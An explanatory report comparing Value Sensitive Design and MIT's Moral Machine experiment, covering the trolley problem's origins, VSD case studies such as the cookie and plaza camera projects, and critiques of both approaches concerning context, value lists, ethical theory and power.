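# Value Sensitive Design and the Moral Machine: two attempts to build ethics into AI, and what they leave out

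## What were the two projects trying to do?

Value Sensitive Design (VSD) is a method for bringing human values into the design of technology. Batya Friedman and colleagues at the University of Washington began developing it in the 1990s for information systems, and designers have since applied it to care robots and other kinds of AI. In VSD, a "value" is something that people consider important in life, with a focus on ethics and morality, such as privacy or trust. The Moral Machine is an online experiment that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched in 2016. Visitors saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die in the crash.

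The two methods have little in common. VSD guides a design team through a whole project, while a session on the Moral Machine consists of thirteen choices on a screen. This report compares them because both respond to the same problem, and because critics have accused both of relying on too simple a picture of ethical life.

Some machines now affect people in ways that call for moral judgement, but the people who could exercise that judgement are not there when the machine acts. A human driver who swerves decides on the spot, or more likely just reacts, while an autonomous vehicle (a car that drives itself without constant human supervision) does what its makers arranged long before. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which reported the MIT results, says that machines no longer only reduce harm but also distribute the harm that remains. For example, should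 a car that cannot save everyone swerve onto one jaywalking teenager to spare its three elderly passengers? Even when a crash is only possible, the car's movements divide the risk among the people on the road. Nobody knows how often real dilemmas arise, since drivers who die in crashes cannot say whether they faced one, and survivors may not have noticed. Awad and colleagues answer that the frequency does not matter, and that however rare the cases are, "we need to agree beforehand". The first claim is disputable, since rarity surely affects how much effort the question deserves, but it is hard to avoid deciding in advance what the car should do.

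The same difficulty arises in more ordinary systems. Wong and Simon (2020), in *Thinking about 'ethics' in the ethics of AI*, imagine an app that residents use to report road damage to the city council, and an algorithm that ranks repairs by those reports. If fewer people in poorer districts own smartphones, fewer reports will come from those districts, and the gap between rich and poor areas may widen. No one in this example weighs one life against another or intends any harm, but someone decided in advance to treat reports as a measure of need.

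Deciding in advance also exposes conflicts that people can otherwise leave unsettled. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) gives the example of a rescue robot. The robot should go to the larger group if the number of lives saved is what counts, but the size of the group should not decide where it goes if everyone has a right to an equal chance of rescue. A human rescuer may never have to say which of these principles she believes, but a programmer has to specify a rule. Spiegel sees some consensus that autonomous AI should be given its norms before it is used, but adds that in practice regulation still usually comes afterward.

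### The process and the rule

Ethics can enter through the process people use to design a system, or through the rule the system itself uses to choose. Wong and Simon take a version of this distinction from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. She calls the methods people use to analyse and evaluate a system's ethical implications "Ethics in Design", and she calls building ethical reasoning into the system's own behaviour "Ethics by Design". Her labels are easy to confuse, so "process" and "rule" are safer names.

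For the road-damage app, a team focused on the process would ask, before anyone writes the ranking, who won't have a phone, whether inspectors should also check the roads, and perhaps whether the council needs the app at all. A team focused on the rule would look for a better formula, such as one that gives more weight to each report from a district with few smartphones.

VSD builds ethics into the design process. Designers who follow it identify who will use a system and who else it will affect, ask which values are at stake for each group, and use those values to guide their technical choices. The finished product need not do any moral reasoning. A web browser, for example, can protect people's privacy by showing them plainly what a site wants to store and letting them refuse.

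The MIT team used the Moral Machine to collect some 40 million human choices about crashes, aiming to "gauge social expectations" of how self-driving cars should behave. They reasoned that even if all ethicists agreed on the right behaviour, their agreement would be useless if citizens rejected it and kept to ordinary cars. This survey doesn't fit neatly into either of the main approaches in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines capable of ethical decisions. Engineers working top-down pick an ethical theory and formalise it, while those working bottom-up have the system learn from examples what people hold to be right. The crash choices look like suitable examples for bottom-up work, but the team did not program any cars. Awad and colleagues also wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion. KQED reported that Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, urged extreme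 caution with the results, not least because the respondents were not a representative sample.

The paper is not quite consistent in this modesty. The author manuscript is subtitled "40 Million Decisions and the Path to Universal Machine Ethics", and it presents the three strongest preferences as possible "essential building blocks for machine ethics" before falling back to "or at least essential topics" for policymakers to consider. The second claim is much weaker. A survey can accurately record what people say and still be unfit to serve as a rule, so the force of any criticism of the experiment depends partly on which claim the authors meant.

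Wong and Simon's criticism is an example. They argue that machine ethics tends towards a "truncated" view of ethics, in which decisions are separated from their social relations and history, and they cite the Moral Machine as a case of this. They want the ethics of self-driving cars to consider poor urban planning and bad roads, which no rule inside the car can fix. This objection is serious if the MIT survey was supposed to supply the rule, but weaker if the survey was supposed to start a public argument about what the rule should be, since that argument could also cover urban planning.

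### The trolley problem

The Moral Machine's crash scenarios are based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will kill some people unless someone diverts it to kill others, though philosophers did not invent it to work out whom vehicles should hit.

The philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) was discussing abortion in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. She wanted to test the doctrine of double effect, a principle in Catholic moral thought under which one may sometimes cause a harm that one foresees but does not intend, even where it would be wrong to aim at the same harm. She compared two cases. In the first, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for an unsolved crime, and a judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from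 one narrow track onto another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Both cases exchange one life for five. Foot asked why we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most of us are appalled at the idea of framing the innocent man.

Foot removed features from the cases to see whether the difference between them survived. To test whether framing the man is worse because it corrupts justice, she supposed that a private individual kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal, and the horror remained. She also set aside a difference in certainty. In real life the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and live, and the driver would not then climb down and kill him, whereas the judge needs his victim dead. She wanted to know whether aiming at a death differs in itself from foreseeing one, and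 if one death had been certain and the other only likely, nobody could have told which difference mattered. She ended up with a different explanation, that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can, but the judge would be injuring one man to help five.

Nine years later Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976), named the puzzle and varied who controls the trolley. *Case Study 2* and similar teaching materials still follow her in this, and the course notes *Thomson’s Other Method of Trolley Cases* quote her cases in full. In one of her cases, Edward is the driver, and if he does nothing he kills five people. In another, Frank is a passenger whose driver has just died of shock, and if Frank does nothing he only lets the five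 die. On Foot's principle, Frank may no more turn the trolley than a surgeon may cut up one healthy man to give his organs to five patients. Thomson assumed that anyone who thinks Edward may turn the trolley will think Frank may too, and concluded that Foot's principle could not explain why the trolley and surgeon cases differ. She proposed instead that it matters whether the agent redirects a threat by doing something to the threat or by doing something to a person.

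Other philosophers continued in the same way. *Case Study 2* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, pairs the later cases with the principles they challenge. In one, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. In another, a switch sends the trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main line, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. Anyone who thinks it permissible to turn that switch has trouble with the principle that one may never use a person merely as a means. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, says that the problem proper needs two examples in which the harms are the same but most people's verdicts differ, so a single picture of a fork in the track shows only half of it. The introduction to Philosophy Talk's *Philippa Foot* (2025) remarks that retellings often omit the original purpose.

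The MIT researchers borrowed Foot and Thomson's method of controlling the features of each case, but used it for a different purpose. Foot's workmen have no ages or social standing because her question was about what the driver does, not who the victims are. The Moral Machine varied those traits, along with some features of the situation, such as whether pedestrians were crossing legally, to estimate how much each one influences the public's judgments. The experiment therefore produces a set of weights, whereas Foot and Thomson wanted a principle that would explain a difference between two verdicts.

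### What counts as context

Critics say that both projects leave out context, but this complaint is hard to assess without a definition of the word. Here, context means the particulars of a situation, the relations and history of the people in it, the norms of their community, the institutions around them, and how all of these change. This is a working definition for testing VSD and the Moral Machine by the same measure, and it comes from neither project.

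Suppose Marta uses a spare key to enter her neighbour Tom's flat while he is away. Whether she did wrong depends on the particulars. It would hardly be wrong if water was coming through her ceiling, but it would be if she wanted to look through his post. If she only wanted to borrow a ladder, their history matters. Perhaps Tom gave her the key last year for this kind of thing, or perhaps he asked for it back after a quarrel and she had kept a copy, which would make entering a betrayal. A camera in the hallway would record the same act in both cases. If they barely know each other, local norms matter more, because in some buildings neighbours walk in and out of each other's homes, while in others entering unasked is a grave intrusion. Institutions matter even for the burst pipe. If a caretaker answers the phone at night, Marta should probably ring him first, but if there is no caretaker and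 the landlord never picks up, going in is the decent thing to do. The particulars also change over time. Tom's sister moved in this spring, and the permission he gave last year doesn't cover walking in on her.

Wong and Simon make a similar point when they say that the Moral Machine lacks the social, cultural and political backgrounds and the personal stories of real accidents. They draw on the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, who thought morality lay in attitudes to life that people work out continuously, and denied that it is "a series of overt choices which take place in a series of specifiable situations". We don't have to go as far as Murdoch to see that "a neighbour entered a flat without asking" is too little information to judge by.

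### Simplification that helps and simplification that distorts

But some details don't matter, such as the colour of Tom's front door. Every description leaves things out and every method for thinking about ethics simplifies, so calling a method too simple is not yet an objection. A simplification helps an inquiry if the missing detail would make no difference to the answer or would only make it harder to see, but distorts the inquiry if restoring that detail would change the answer.

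Whether leaving out chance distorts a case depends on the question. Foot was right to remove it from her tram case, given what she wanted to know. But an engineer deciding how much room a car should leave a cyclist has to weigh chances, and can't learn how to do that from a scenario in which everyone's fate is certain. Lillehammer reports a similar complaint from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who objects to the influence that cases with few actors, few options and fixed outcomes have gained over moral philosophy. He also reports a reply from Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, who argue that imposing a risk on someone is itself a kind of harm, so a version of double effect can cover uncertain cases too. This is the right kind of defence because it puts chance back into the case and tries to show that the principle still holds.

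A less obvious mistake is to apply a clear result from one case to a different one. Thomson opens her paper with two husbands who both want their wives dead. Alfred puts cleaning fluid in his wife's coffee. Bert's wife puts it in her own by mistake, and Bert, who has the antidote, keeps it from her. Bert seems just as bad as Alfred, and some people conclude that killing is no worse than letting die. The two cases are closely matched, but they directly support only the claim that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in this pair. Showing that it doesn't matter for a transplant surgeon either would take a separate argument. Thomson ends by warning that nobody can mechanically apply the thesis that killing is worse than letting die to abortion, euthanasia or scarce medical resources: "The cases have to be looked at individually."

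The Moral Machine's designers defend their bare scenarios with an argument Foot would have recognised. Realistic crashes would mix so many factors that nobody could tell which ones had changed people's answers. This is a fair reason to leave out details such as the weather, but a weaker reason to offer only two outcomes and no way to reject both, because that format may have shaped the answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the trolley-type format itself produced the public's apparent wish for cars to treat some lives as worth more than others.

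With VSD, the doubt is about the word "value". A team that writes down "privacy" and "trust" before it has met anyone has a list it can work with, but it may have missed values that the people concerned would have named, or assumed that privacy means the same thing on a hospital ward as in an office.

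## How does Value Sensitive Design work?

The founders of VSD wanted designers to think carefully about what a word like "privacy" means and to ask people about it, so that each could correct the other. Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide the work into three kinds of investigation in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system will affect, which values are at stake and what each value means. In an empirical investigation, they study the people affected, using anything from interviews to heart-rate monitors. In a technical investigation, they examine how an existing design helps or hinders a value, or build something that supports it better.

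Friedman and her co-authors think VSD needs all three because a technology makes some values easier to realise without determining what people do with it. An online office calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail makes staff accountable to each other and makes privacy difficult. A designer can learn this by examining the software. But whether anyone minds, or starts entering fake appointments to hide their free time, depends on the office, so the designer has to go there to find out.

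The definitions chosen in the conceptual part affect what a team builds. Friedman and colleagues treat trust as a relation between people, in which someone is vulnerable to others and believes that they won't harm her even though they could. The Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, an American advisory body, had used the word to describe systems that perform as expected. A team using the second definition could make an online shop's servers reliable without asking whether customers have reason to believe in the seller's good will.

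### Cookies and informed consent

An early test of the method concerned cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Friedman and colleagues cite a 2000 US Federal Trade Commission report that found that 59% of the sites that collected identifying information neither told visitors nor asked for their consent. In a Harris poll from the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for their consent.

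The team began with a conceptual investigation of informed consent. They used the Belmont Report, a set of American guidelines for protecting human research subjects, to develop five criteria. "Informed" covers disclosure of the likely benefits and harms, and comprehension, which means that the person interprets the disclosure correctly. "Consent" covers voluntariness, competence and agreement. Agreement means that the person has a reasonably clear chance to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

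They then used the criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed over five years from 1995. Cookies had become more visible and users had more options. But in 1999 both browsers still accepted every cookie by default, and neither explained what harm or benefit a cookie might bring. Internet Explorer users who wanted to refuse third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the one whose site they are visiting, had to refuse them one at a time. The browsers did disclose some information about cookies, so a team without a definition of disclosure might easily have judged their disclosure adequate.

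Next the team redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. A sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise, and users could click on an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it. Evaluations during this work led the team to add a sixth criterion to their definition, minimal distraction, which requires a browser to satisfy the other five without unduly diverting people from what they are doing. If a browser keeps asking for permission, people become numb to the requests and accept or decline even important ones by rote.

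The team probably couldn't have got the sixth criterion from the Belmont Report alone, since research subjects don't face dozens of consent forms in a morning. The case is good evidence that the three investigations can improve one another, but weaker evidence that the method protects users, because the chapter gives no figures on how many people tried the new browser or whether they made better decisions with it.

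### Finding the stakeholders

VSD considers both direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by the system without using it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, which designers have often built for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, with too little regard for patients' privacy.

One person can belong to both groups, like an urban planner who uses a traffic simulation at work and lives in the district she is planning. Almost anybody could count as an indirect stakeholder, so a team has to limit which groups it considers. The rule of thumb is to give priority to groups that the system affects strongly and to large groups that it affects somewhat. Advocates should represent children or frail elderly people who can't represent themselves. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman,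 Hendry and Borning, 2017) adds that designers should give reasons for the groups they include, and that their reasons for leaving a group out can matter just as much. Looking for stakeholders in this way can identify people the team might have overlooked, such as the bus drivers in a project on a phone app for passengers.

The team then lists how each group might benefit or suffer, and identifies the values behind those benefits and harms. People can't always name their values when asked directly, so the 2006 chapter recommends asking "Why?" more than once. In its example, an elderly person dislikes a video system in her home. When asked why, she says she doesn't mind her family knowing that she has visitors, since it stops them worrying, but she doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. When asked why again, she says she might have a new friend who is none of their business. Knowing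 this, a designer could try a system that shows that somebody is there but hides the face.

### The plaza and the office window

Researchers at the University of Washington began the plaza study with the direct stakeholders, testing whether a screen could give office workers some of the benefits of a real window. They mounted a high-definition camera on a campus building and showed the live view of a plaza and fountain on a 50-inch screen that covered an office window. Friedman and colleagues report preliminary results in which people looked at the screen as often as at the real window. But when people gazed for thirty seconds or more, the real window did more to help them recover from mild stress.

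In the conceptual investigation, the team had also considered the people crossing the plaza, whose faces and gestures were recognisable on the screen. *The Watcher and the Watched* (Friedman, Kahn and colleagues, 2006) describes two further studies of what these people thought. For the first, research staff at a card table in the plaza recruited 750 passers-by (384 men, 364 women and two who gave no gender) to fill in a short survey. Respondents read about the camera and chose from a list of reactions, ranging from "that's cool" to "violated", before any mention of privacy. They then answered whether the display violated their privacy. Those who said yes also answered whether the law should restrict such displays, and whether a big sign by the fountain would solve the problem. For the second study, the team interviewed 120 people in four conditions, some in the office looking out and others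 in the plaza on camera.

Most participants thought that people keep at least some privacy in public. According to the University of Washington's *When it comes to privacy, gender matters* (2006), 55% of those surveyed expressed some concern about their image being collected in public and displayed elsewhere, and a follow-up in Stockholm found a similar pattern. Reasons for concern included physical safety, psychological wellbeing and the lack of consent. More women than men were concerned, whether the screen was nearby or in Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would watch it.

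Men in the plaza also raised more concerns than men watching the screen, whereas women were equally concerned in both places. The researchers suggested that women feel more vulnerable, especially about their physical safety, and bring that concern into more of their roles in life.

We can't generalise from the survey to the public, because it took place on one American campus and 56% of the respondents were between 18 and 25. The interview groups were also quite small, with only 30 people in the plaza. Still, the result about men strongly supports the method, because a team that asked only the men who used the screen would have underestimated how much other men objected to being on it. The researchers also searched 1,574 papers on human-computer interaction from 2000 to 2004 and found 32 with empirical findings on privacy, none of which included an analysis of gender.

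None of this determines what to build. Friedman and colleagues conclude that future displays should respond to the ways men and women may perceive harms differently. That conclusion leaves open whether to put up a sign, blur the faces or take the camera down.

### Handling value tensions

The screen benefits the people in the office but disadvantages the people outside. In VSD this is a value tension, where supporting one value, or one group's values, undermines another. The 2006 chapter advises designers to treat most tensions as design constraints and look for a solution that satisfies both sides reasonably well. For example, a blurred video link between two offices lets colleagues see that someone is in without showing what she is doing.

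A method called "value dams and flows" helps a team choose among many options. As Friedman and colleagues explain in their survey of methods, the team first removes any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams). It then favours the remaining options that a good percentage find appealing (the flows). Unlike in majority voting, a few strong objections outweigh a lot of mild approval. In the plaza case, this method might well rule out a clear picture, but "some concern" is not the same as strong objection, and the team would still have to decide how many objections make a dam.

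Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes conflicts between values from conflicts between people. His example of the first is a car that should be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy but is harder to fit with airbags and anti-lock brakes. Designers can put the two values on a common scale and look for the best total, or set a minimum for each and accept a design that meets both. They can also look for another adequate way to specify sustainability or safety, or invent a car that avoids the conflict.

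People who disagree may be able to negotiate, but Van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect marginalised groups and future generations. He also describes a kind of agreement in which people accept the same design requirements but still disagree, to some extent, about the values behind them.

Some tensions are easier to resolve with a policy than with a technical feature. In one project at a large software company, staff were to share knowledge through a common database, where asking or answering questions could affect their reputations. The designers combined technical features, such as anonymous posting, with management policies on how contributions would count in annual performance reviews.

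Designers have their own values. The makers of UrbanSim, a simulation of how cities grow under different policies, leaned towards protecting the environment, but they had committed the project to treating environmental and economic concerns even-handedly, and they scheduled regular design reviews to check that they were doing so. Fairness also meant not favouring cars over walking, so the simulation needed a finer spatial scale than modelling cars alone would have required.

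### The thirteen values

A team can start with Friedman and colleagues' table of thirteen values that designers often encounter. Each has a working definition, shortened here.

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Human welfare | Physical, material and psychological well-being |
| Ownership and property | A right to possess, use, manage, earn from and bequeath an object or information |
| Privacy | A claim or right to determine what others may learn about oneself |
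| Freedom from bias | Absence of systematic unfairness towards individuals or groups |
| Universal usability | Everyone can use the technology successfully |
| Trust | Expectations between people who can show good will, feel vulnerable and experience betrayal |
| Autonomy | The ability to decide, plan and act in pursuit of one's own goals |
| Informed consent | Agreement that meets the five criteria of the cookie project |
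| Accountability | The possibility of tracing actions to the person or institution responsible |
| Courtesy | Politeness and consideration |
| Identity | People's understanding of who they are over time |
| Calmness | A peaceful and composed state of mind |
| Environmental sustainability | Meeting present needs without compromising future generations |

The authors describe the table as a heuristic for suggesting values to consider, "definitely not intended as a complete list". Many of the values, from human welfare to accountability, depend on moral theories about duties or consequences. The authors chose courtesy, identity, calmness and sustainability because these relate to system design. They also admit that the values overlap.

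An earlier draft by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, *Value Sensitive Design* (June 2003), made a bolder claim. It lists twelve values, courtesy not among them, and suggests that these have "a distinctive claim on resources in the design process". In their book *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) say that almost the same phrase in another 2003 publication was meant to cover human values in general, and that the wording was unfortunately ambiguous. The June draft is hard to read that way, since it attaches the claim to the twelve values in its table. Whatever the original intent, a team that treats the list as a ranking of what deserves money, rather than as a set of prompts it can add to, may not ask its stakeholders what else they value.

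Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that any list of values risks favoring those it includes and the groups who see themselves reflected in it. They kept the list because without one, a team has to identify and define every value from scratch, and because in 2003, when human values got little attention in design, naming some helped make them a legitimate concern.

The list rests on a claim that people everywhere hold certain values but express them differently. Friedman and colleagues give the example of Inuit families in igloos, who maintain some forms of privacy through conventions rather than the separate rooms of most Western homes. The more abstractly one describes a value, the less cultural variation one will see and the more universal it will look. They present universality as an empirical claim, based on psychological and anthropological research, and make it only for some values. Critics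 dispute even this limited claim. If it were true, a designer would still learn little from it, because a family in an igloo and a family in a Seattle apartment could both value privacy and want quite different things from a camera in the home.

### From animal welfare to floor space

Van de Poel proposes a "values hierarchy" for turning a value into design requirements. Designers first translate the value into norms, which define what respecting it means in a particular setting. They then translate the norms into requirements specific enough for an engineer to build from, such as a numerical limit.

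The designers have to decide what they mean by the value before they start. If privacy in a health app means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, users need a way to choose who sees what and to change their minds. Some philosophers think privacy means that information flows only where the norms of a setting allow, as when a patient's data goes to her doctor but not to her employer. On this view, designers have to work out those norms beforehand and build them into the app.

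His best-known example is housing for laying hens, which the Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports from one of his lectures. The value is animal welfare, and the norms that serve it include enough living space for each hen and the provision of laying nests. The norm about space leads to requirements of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area. A designer can also start with the requirements and ask what each one is for, which may reveal values that nobody had stated.

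Each step requires a judgement. Someone had to decide that 450 square centimetres, less than three quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, was "enough", because that figure can't be deduced from the idea of animal welfare. Writing the steps down lets people see where they disagree. A farmer and a campaigner might both accept the norm about living space but argue over the number, or they might find that one of them understands welfare as meeting a hen's natural needs and the other as how the hen feels.

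Audience members asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. The Delft Design for Values Institute reports that Van de Poel agreed that the question of what to design matters morally, but said his approach doesn't cover it. This is a large gap, because a tidy hierarchy can make a cage look better justified than it is. European legislators eventually took up the question. The EU has prohibited conventional battery cages since 2012, according to Compassion in Food Business' *Laying hens business case for a cage free transition* (2024), so the figures are now historical.

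### An algorithm for Wikipedia

In *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design* (2018), Zhu, Yu and colleagues adapted VSD to algorithms that help people make decisions. Developers usually build such an algorithm by choosing something to predict, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and training a model on past records. Zhu and colleagues objected that a single target rarely captures everything that matters in a decision, and that a model trained on past judgments may repeat past mistakes.

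Their alternative has five steps:

1. Identify the people who will use the algorithm or feel its effects, and study their values and goals.
2. Choose an algorithmic approach in the light of what they value, and build prototypes.
3. Work out with the community how to introduce the prototypes, recruit participants and gather feedback.
4. Deploy the algorithm and refine it in response to the feedback.
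5. Evaluate whether stakeholders accept it, whether it is accurate and what it does to the community.

The team tried this on the English Wikipedia, where volunteers form groups called WikiProjects to improve coverage of a topic such as military history or medicine. These groups were in decline. There had once been about 2,157, but in July 2017 only 506 were active, and only 12% of those had more than ten active members. Zhu and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would suggest suitable new members to the organisers.

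Wikipedia's editors had reasons to be wary. Automated tools that undid poor edits had also driven away well-meaning beginners, despite the community's rule not to "bite" newcomers. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, had introduced an image viewer whose defects hid the authorship and licensing of pictures, and the resulting dispute badly damaged trust between developers and editors. By 2017, researchers who disrupted the community could lose their editing privileges under Wikipedia's policies.

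Zhu and colleagues identified three groups of stakeholders: newcomers, organisers and the Wikipedia community. They took the needs of newcomers and the community from earlier research. To learn what organisers needed, they posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects and heard from 59 members of 17 projects, 29 of whom said explicitly that they were very interested in recruiting. The team asked what organisers needed to know about a person before inviting them, and used the answers in designing the system. The algorithm recommended people, but the organisers decided whom to invite.

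The whole process took nine months. For six of those months, 16 organisers from 18 projects used the tool, received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations. They invited experienced and inexperienced editors equally. Invited editors who were experienced but new to a project became significantly more active in it than a baseline group, but the paper's summary of its findings includes no such gain for inexperienced editors.

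These results are encouraging but modest. The organisers who used the tool may have been the keenest to recruit, and nobody built a version by the usual method for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the success came from consulting people first. The team also relied on earlier research for the newcomers' side, although the algorithm would be sorting the newcomers. And while Zhu and colleagues took their definition of "value" from VSD, they used the word interchangeably with "motivations", "needs" and "interests", which makes the project closer to careful user research than to ethics. They concede that their method may cost more than the usual one. In 2020 researchers used the same approach to interview people with a stake in Wikipedia's machine-learning system for predicting the quality of edits.

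### IEEE 7000

Friedman and colleagues survey fourteen VSD methods and expect designers to adapt them. This freedom suits a research group better than a company that wants to show a client or a regulator what it did. Van de Poel lists value-based engineering among the approaches related to VSD, citing Sarah Spiekermann. In 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body, published a formal standard with similar ideas, IEEE 7000, which sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. An organisation that follows it asks stakeholders about the values at stake, sets priorities among them and turns them into requirements that it can trace back to those values. The standard doesn't fix which values should take priority, so two companies could follow it and build very different products.

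## What does Value Sensitive Design leave out, and how do its defenders answer?

Much of the criticism of VSD comes from people who use it. In November 2016, 41 researchers from Australia, Europe and the United States spent a week in Leiden, in the Netherlands, discussing what the method still lacked. Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) published the results in *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, for which small groups of participants each wrote about one problem. The topics include power, ethical theory, algorithms that learn, and conflicts between values.

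Calling a weakness a "grand challenge" makes it easier to admit, because it presents a fault as a research opportunity. But the organisers also said that a grand challenge should allow substantial progress within ten years. That decade ends in November 2026, so it is fair to ask how much progress they have made.

### Universal values and local meanings

Critics object both to VSD's claim that some values are universal and to its list of thirteen values. Friedman and colleagues report that Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued in 2009 that such a list raises the standing of the values on it. By 2012 Borning, who had helped write the list, and Michael Muller had found problems both in treating values as universal and in treating them as purely local.

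A list of values can miss some that matter to a particular group, as a study of autistic university students shows. *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design* (Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues, 2024) describes how Annuska Zolyomi and others interviewed these students, and the disability staff who support them, about teamwork in their classes. The values that emerged were freedom from stigma, individual comfort, social comfort, social connection and team cohesion. None of these is among the thirteen in the 2006 table. A designer could treat comfort as part of "human welfare", but might then try to make the software restful without asking whether it singles a student out in front of her classmates.

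Even when a list of values includes the right word, the people concerned may mean something different by it. Gammon and colleagues cite JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, who argue that values exist in people's experiences and practices, so the same value can look very different in another time or place. JafariNaimi and her co-authors propose treating values as hypotheses. A designer who thinks privacy matters in a hospital ward would have to find out whether it does, and in what form.

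Adding values to the 2006 list, which was open to additions, doesn't answer the objection. After studying older people in Australia, Oliver Burmeister and two colleagues proposed "freedom" as a further core value. Ian King and Annuska Zolyomi, who wrote the workshop's challenge on framing values, take this as a sign that universal values are hard to identify, and warn of the danger of imposing a set of values on others. They also ask who would have the moral authority to settle an official list.

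Relying entirely on local standards also has dangers. In 2023 Martin and colleagues proposed designing for norms instead of values, arguing that norms describe behaviour better and avoid the Western bias of value lists. Gammon and colleagues answer that norms can also reinforce inequality within a community. Suppose husbands in some households normally read their wives' messages. A messaging app that respected this norm would give the husbands access, and a designer who refused to build it would need a reason from outside the household.

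The objection therefore succeeds against starting from a ready-made list of values, but it doesn't rule out moral claims that hold across communities. VSD's defenders have conceded roughly this much: they no longer insist on universal values, and Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the method should commit to any.

### What people value and what is right

People can consider the wrong things important. The residents of an apartment block might ask for an entrance camera that alerts them to anyone who doesn't look as if they live there, and sincerely want it for safety. A VSD team would identify the visitors as indirect stakeholders and record a tension between the residents' safety and the visitors' freedom from bias. But the team can't learn from interviews alone that the residents' wish deserves less weight if it rests on prejudice. If the team discounts the wish, it does so on moral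 grounds that didn't come from the interviews.

Critics conclude that VSD needs an ethical theory. Friedman and colleagues cite Manders-Huits for the point that a theory can justify putting some values ahead of others. Christiane Grünloh, Naomi Jacobs and Ibo van de Poel, who wrote the workshop's challenge on value tensions, are sympathetic. They think a theory could make a team's decisions more systematic and easier for others to follow, and could stop the team from relying too heavily on its own preferences or those of the most powerful stakeholders.

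Choosing the theory is difficult. Someone who counts only total welfare might allow the camera if enough residents slept better, while someone who starts from rights would probably forbid it anyway. A team could choose a theory for each project, as designers of care robots have done with the ethics of care, but it could then choose one that justifies its product. Grünloh and her co-authors add that some conflicts, such as certain ones between liberty and equality, may have no resolution because the two values share no common measure. They say that VSD researchers have given this possibility too little attention.

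A theory might be most useful before the design work starts. Another group at the workshop, writing about professional practice, asked whether VSD should include a more basic ethical analysis, and gave "secure killing machines" as an example of a dilemma. A team could consult soldiers, make a weapon secure and keep a record of who fired it without asking whether anyone should build it. Van de Poel's battery cage raised the same problem.

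Defenders have not answered this objection. They still list as open questions whether VSD needs an ethical theory, who should supply the expertise, and at what stage. But the objection may prove less than the critics want, because doctors and judges make and defend moral decisions without first settling which ethical theory is true. The team with the camera could likewise argue that a person's appearance is no reason to treat him as an intruder, without deciding whether rights or consequences are fundamental. VSD's conceptual investigations allow that kind of argument but don't require it, so a team can finish a project without saying why it sided with the visitors or the residents.

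### Who gets asked

VSD's defenders fully concede the criticism about power. In Friedman and colleagues' paper, Borning and four co-authors write that VSD theory and projects "have not directly addressed the issue of power". With a few exceptions, they say, project teams have assumed that their own practices, the organisation's policies or the law would support doing the right thing. Yet researchers decide which stakeholders to hear and in what order, and they choose the concepts that determine what counts as a finding.

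Gammon and colleagues apply this criticism to the plaza study. Friedman's team questioned both the people watching through the camera and the people it filmed, but all of them were on a university campus and perhaps more privileged than most. In the United States, some racial groups and poorer communities live under much heavier surveillance. Someone the police often stop may feel differently about a camera than a student crossing the plaza between lectures does. Gammon and colleagues trace the omission to VSD's practice of starting from a particular technology, because a team that asks who will encounter the window won't hear from people who never go near it. This is a little harsh on the original researchers, who were studying that camera and had good reason to question the people it filmed.

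Gammon and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their own backgrounds and consider how these may have affected their choices. They also recommend seeking out people designers usually overlook, as Zolyomi's team did when it interviewed autistic students instead of their teachers and classmates. Such interviews can change what a team knows, whereas a statement about the researcher's background mostly helps readers judge the results and still lets the researcher decide whose views to include.

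Engineers may also lack the power to apply VSD within their companies. An engineer who has learned the method may work for a manager who thinks that time spent on values is time taken from making money. Gammon and colleagues want students to learn how to find allies, when to resist and when to conform, and how to seek support from others in the same position. This advice is sensible, but it implies that a designer can follow the method well and still be overruled.

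VSD has been slow to address power by the workshop's own ten-year standard. Borning and his co-authors were still asking in their paper which theories of power VSD might adopt. Three years later, Gammon and colleagues wrote that the framework did not explicitly address power beyond recognising direct and indirect stakeholders as legitimate.

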